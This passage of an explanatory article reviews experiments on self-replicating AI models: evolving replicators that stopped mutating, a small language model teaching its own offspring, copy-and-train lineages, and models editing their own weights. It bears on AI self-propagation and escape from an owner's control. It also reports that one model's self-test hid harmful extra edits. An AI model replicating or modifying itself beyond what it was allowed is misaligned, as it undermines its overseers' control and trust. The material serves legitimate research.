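Hintze ran 100 populations of 100 replicators at each of four mutation rates, for up to 5,000 generations. The original controller handled 50% of the blocks correctly, and about 90% of replicators worked at first.

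| Weights changed per copy, on average | Average score at the end | Best population's score | Replicators that still worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 57% | 65% | Most populations died out |
| 0.32 | 59% | 73% | 26% |
| 0.11 | 60% | 77% | 61% |
| 0.03 | 57% | 68% | 75% |

At the highest rate, 75 of the 100 populations died out. Lower rates did less damage, but none produced a good player, even though handling one more block correctly raised a replicator's fitness by 20%. A population that lasted 5,000 generations made up to 500,000 copies, more than 200 times as many as the lineage that learned to play perfectly. (The two experiments also used different rules for choosing parents, so the comparison is rough.)

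Hintze blames the lack of a boundary between the controller and the rest. The copying code made up about 70% of the text, so most weight changes that affected the text damaged that code. Large language models tolerate small weight changes better than these models did. These models had only 10,761 weights and had to recite about 2,000 characters almost perfectly, so they probably had little room for error.

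Twelve populations at the highest mutation rate survived because they stopped mutating. In all twelve, nearly every working replicator had the same two-character error, which turned the instruction that changes the weights into a comment, so all later copies were exact. The error gave its carriers the same immediate advantage that non-mutating programs had in Avida. When Hintze then gave exact copies a fitness of zero, all 80 populations in that experiment died out.

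Hintze concludes that evolution in such replicators may limit itself. Selection lowers mutation rates in organisms too, but drift and the resources needed for accurate copying keep them above zero. A program needs almost no extra resources to copy itself perfectly. The twelve populations are good evidence that evolution can limit itself without anyone intending it, though most populations at that mutation rate died out instead.

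But the argument applies only to copying errors. If the members of a population of exact copies can still design a better successor, the population is not locked in Harris's sense, and its owner should not assume that it will stay the same.

### What a child learns from its parent

All these models were tiny, so Hintze also tested whether a general-purpose language model could reproduce by teaching. The parent was Qwen3-0.6B, one of the smallest such models, which has 0.6 billion weights and was trained on about 36 trillion tokens. It is too small to write the description needed for making offspring, so Hintze first trained it to recite one. The child started with random weights and learned from text that the parent generated. It also learned to recite the description, which is needed for making further offspring.

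Training a child on 2 billion tokens took two days on a data-center GPU, which cost $100 to $200 to rent, or three days on a gaming card. The child had lost much of its parent's ability, but it recited the description in working form in 13 of 16 attempts, and 11 of those were exact.

| Test | Parent | Child |
|---|---|---|
| Facts answered, out of 100 | 79 | 28 |
| Easy programming tasks, share of attempts that succeeded | 81% | 39% |
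| Medium programming tasks | 64% | 14% |
| Hard programming tasks | 34% | 0% |

On seven standard tests, the child had 36% of its parent's advantage over guessing. If every generation kept the same share, grandchildren would have 13% of the original model's advantage and great-grandchildren about 5%. More training would help, but it isn't clear how much. One curve fitted to the results levels off at 41%, but a straight line fits equally well.

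Better children would also take a long time to train. Training one on 10 billion tokens would take 10 to 16 days, and training 100 would take about four and a half years on a single gaming card. Hintze trained only one grandchild, on much less text, and it had no working offspring. The experiment shows that a general-purpose model can pass on its description, but not that such a lineage can continue for many generations.

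Part of the loss is a form of drift. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, shows that when a child learns only from a sample of its parent's output, a simple model of the process is mathematically identical to drift in a finite population. If a fact makes up a share p of the parent's output and the child sees n samples, the chance that the child never encounters it is about

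$$e^{-np}$$

A fact that appears on average once in 10,000 samples has a 37% chance of being absent from a given set of 10,000. If it is absent, the child cannot pass it on. Common facts are much less likely to be lost. This fits Hintze's results, in which the child retained half of the facts in which its parent had the highest confidence and a quarter of the others, although too little training probably also contributed.

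Adding real data in every generation counteracts this drift. Gilestro finds that the number of real samples matters, not their share of the training data. With m real samples per generation, a lineage keeps roughly 2m/(2m + 1) of the original diversity, as long as most of the data comes from the parent. One sample preserves two-thirds of it and ten preserve 95%. But diversity is an overall measure, and preserving a particular rare fact takes many more samples. The owner would have to add about 10,000 real samples per generation to have a 63% chance each time of including a fact that appears in one sample in 10,000.

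### Copying a model and training the copy

Hintze suggests preserving what the parent has learned with less computation, by copying the weights exactly and then training the copy a little further on a collection of texts. The copy would inherit the texts along with the weights, and the texts would vary from one generation to the next. Hintze did not test this and knows of no one who has. The idea looks promising because a bad text would probably make the training less useful without damaging the copying code. Hintze calls it "Lamarckian self-modification" rather than Darwinian evolution because offspring would inherit what their parents had learned.

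In an experiment by Gilestro, three lineages started from the same model with 1.5 billion weights. In each generation, a child copied the adapter that its parent had trained, then trained it further on a new skill, such as answering science questions, and on some examples of older skills. After six generations, the lineages averaged about 80% across all six skills and had not got worse at the first skill they learned. So copying followed by training avoids most of the loss that comes with teaching a child from nothing. But Gilestro chose the skills and the training examples, and no texts mutated, so the experiment tested designed training rather than evolution.

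The same experiment showed that combining lineages, which Müller and colleagues expect to speed up the evolution of AI systems, can do harm if the results aren't checked. Averaging the adapters of three specialists a single time produced a model with 65% accuracy, compared with 59% for the best specialist. But when lineages were averaged with one another in every generation, accuracy fell from 65% to 27%. When the system could test each combination and reject it, the lineages did as well as those that never combined, but no better.

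### Choosing a change instead of guessing

*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, November 2026) compared how models of different sizes edit their own weights. Each model had access to its weights and could test its edits on practice problems. Models with 4 billion and 9 billion weights added random noise to their weights, after which they could not solve any of the problems. A model with 27 billion weights examined its own internal activity, made small edits and kept those that its tests supported.

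In eight sessions under the stricter of two procedures, the largest model submitted three edits and withdrew the others. The best edit raised the model's accuracy on new mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Under the other procedure, the edit it submitted raised accuracy by only 1.1 percentage points.

The large model also made mistakes. In another task, the researchers damaged one part of a copy so badly that it solved nothing. The large model found and fixed the damaged part but also altered 19 healthy ones, and accuracy rose to 33%. Fixing only the damaged part would have raised it to 55%, close to the undamaged model's 58.5%. The model's own test of its repair showed an improvement, which gave no obvious sign that most of the changes were unnecessary or harmful.

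These results favor informed edits over noise, but they don't settle how design compares with blind variation. The model that chose its edits well was also larger than the ones that guessed, nobody ran a long evolutionary search with the same amount of computation, and none of the edited models reproduced.

None of the other 2026 experiments gave a designer and blind variation equal budgets. Hintze's block-catching game would be a convenient first test, because blind variation needed 1.25 hours on one GPU to find a perfect controller. A language model could have the same computing time to design one. The model might win easily, because the game is simple enough to reason through. A fairer test would use tasks for which nobody knows a good strategy, and would count the computation the designer uses for thinking as well as for testing.
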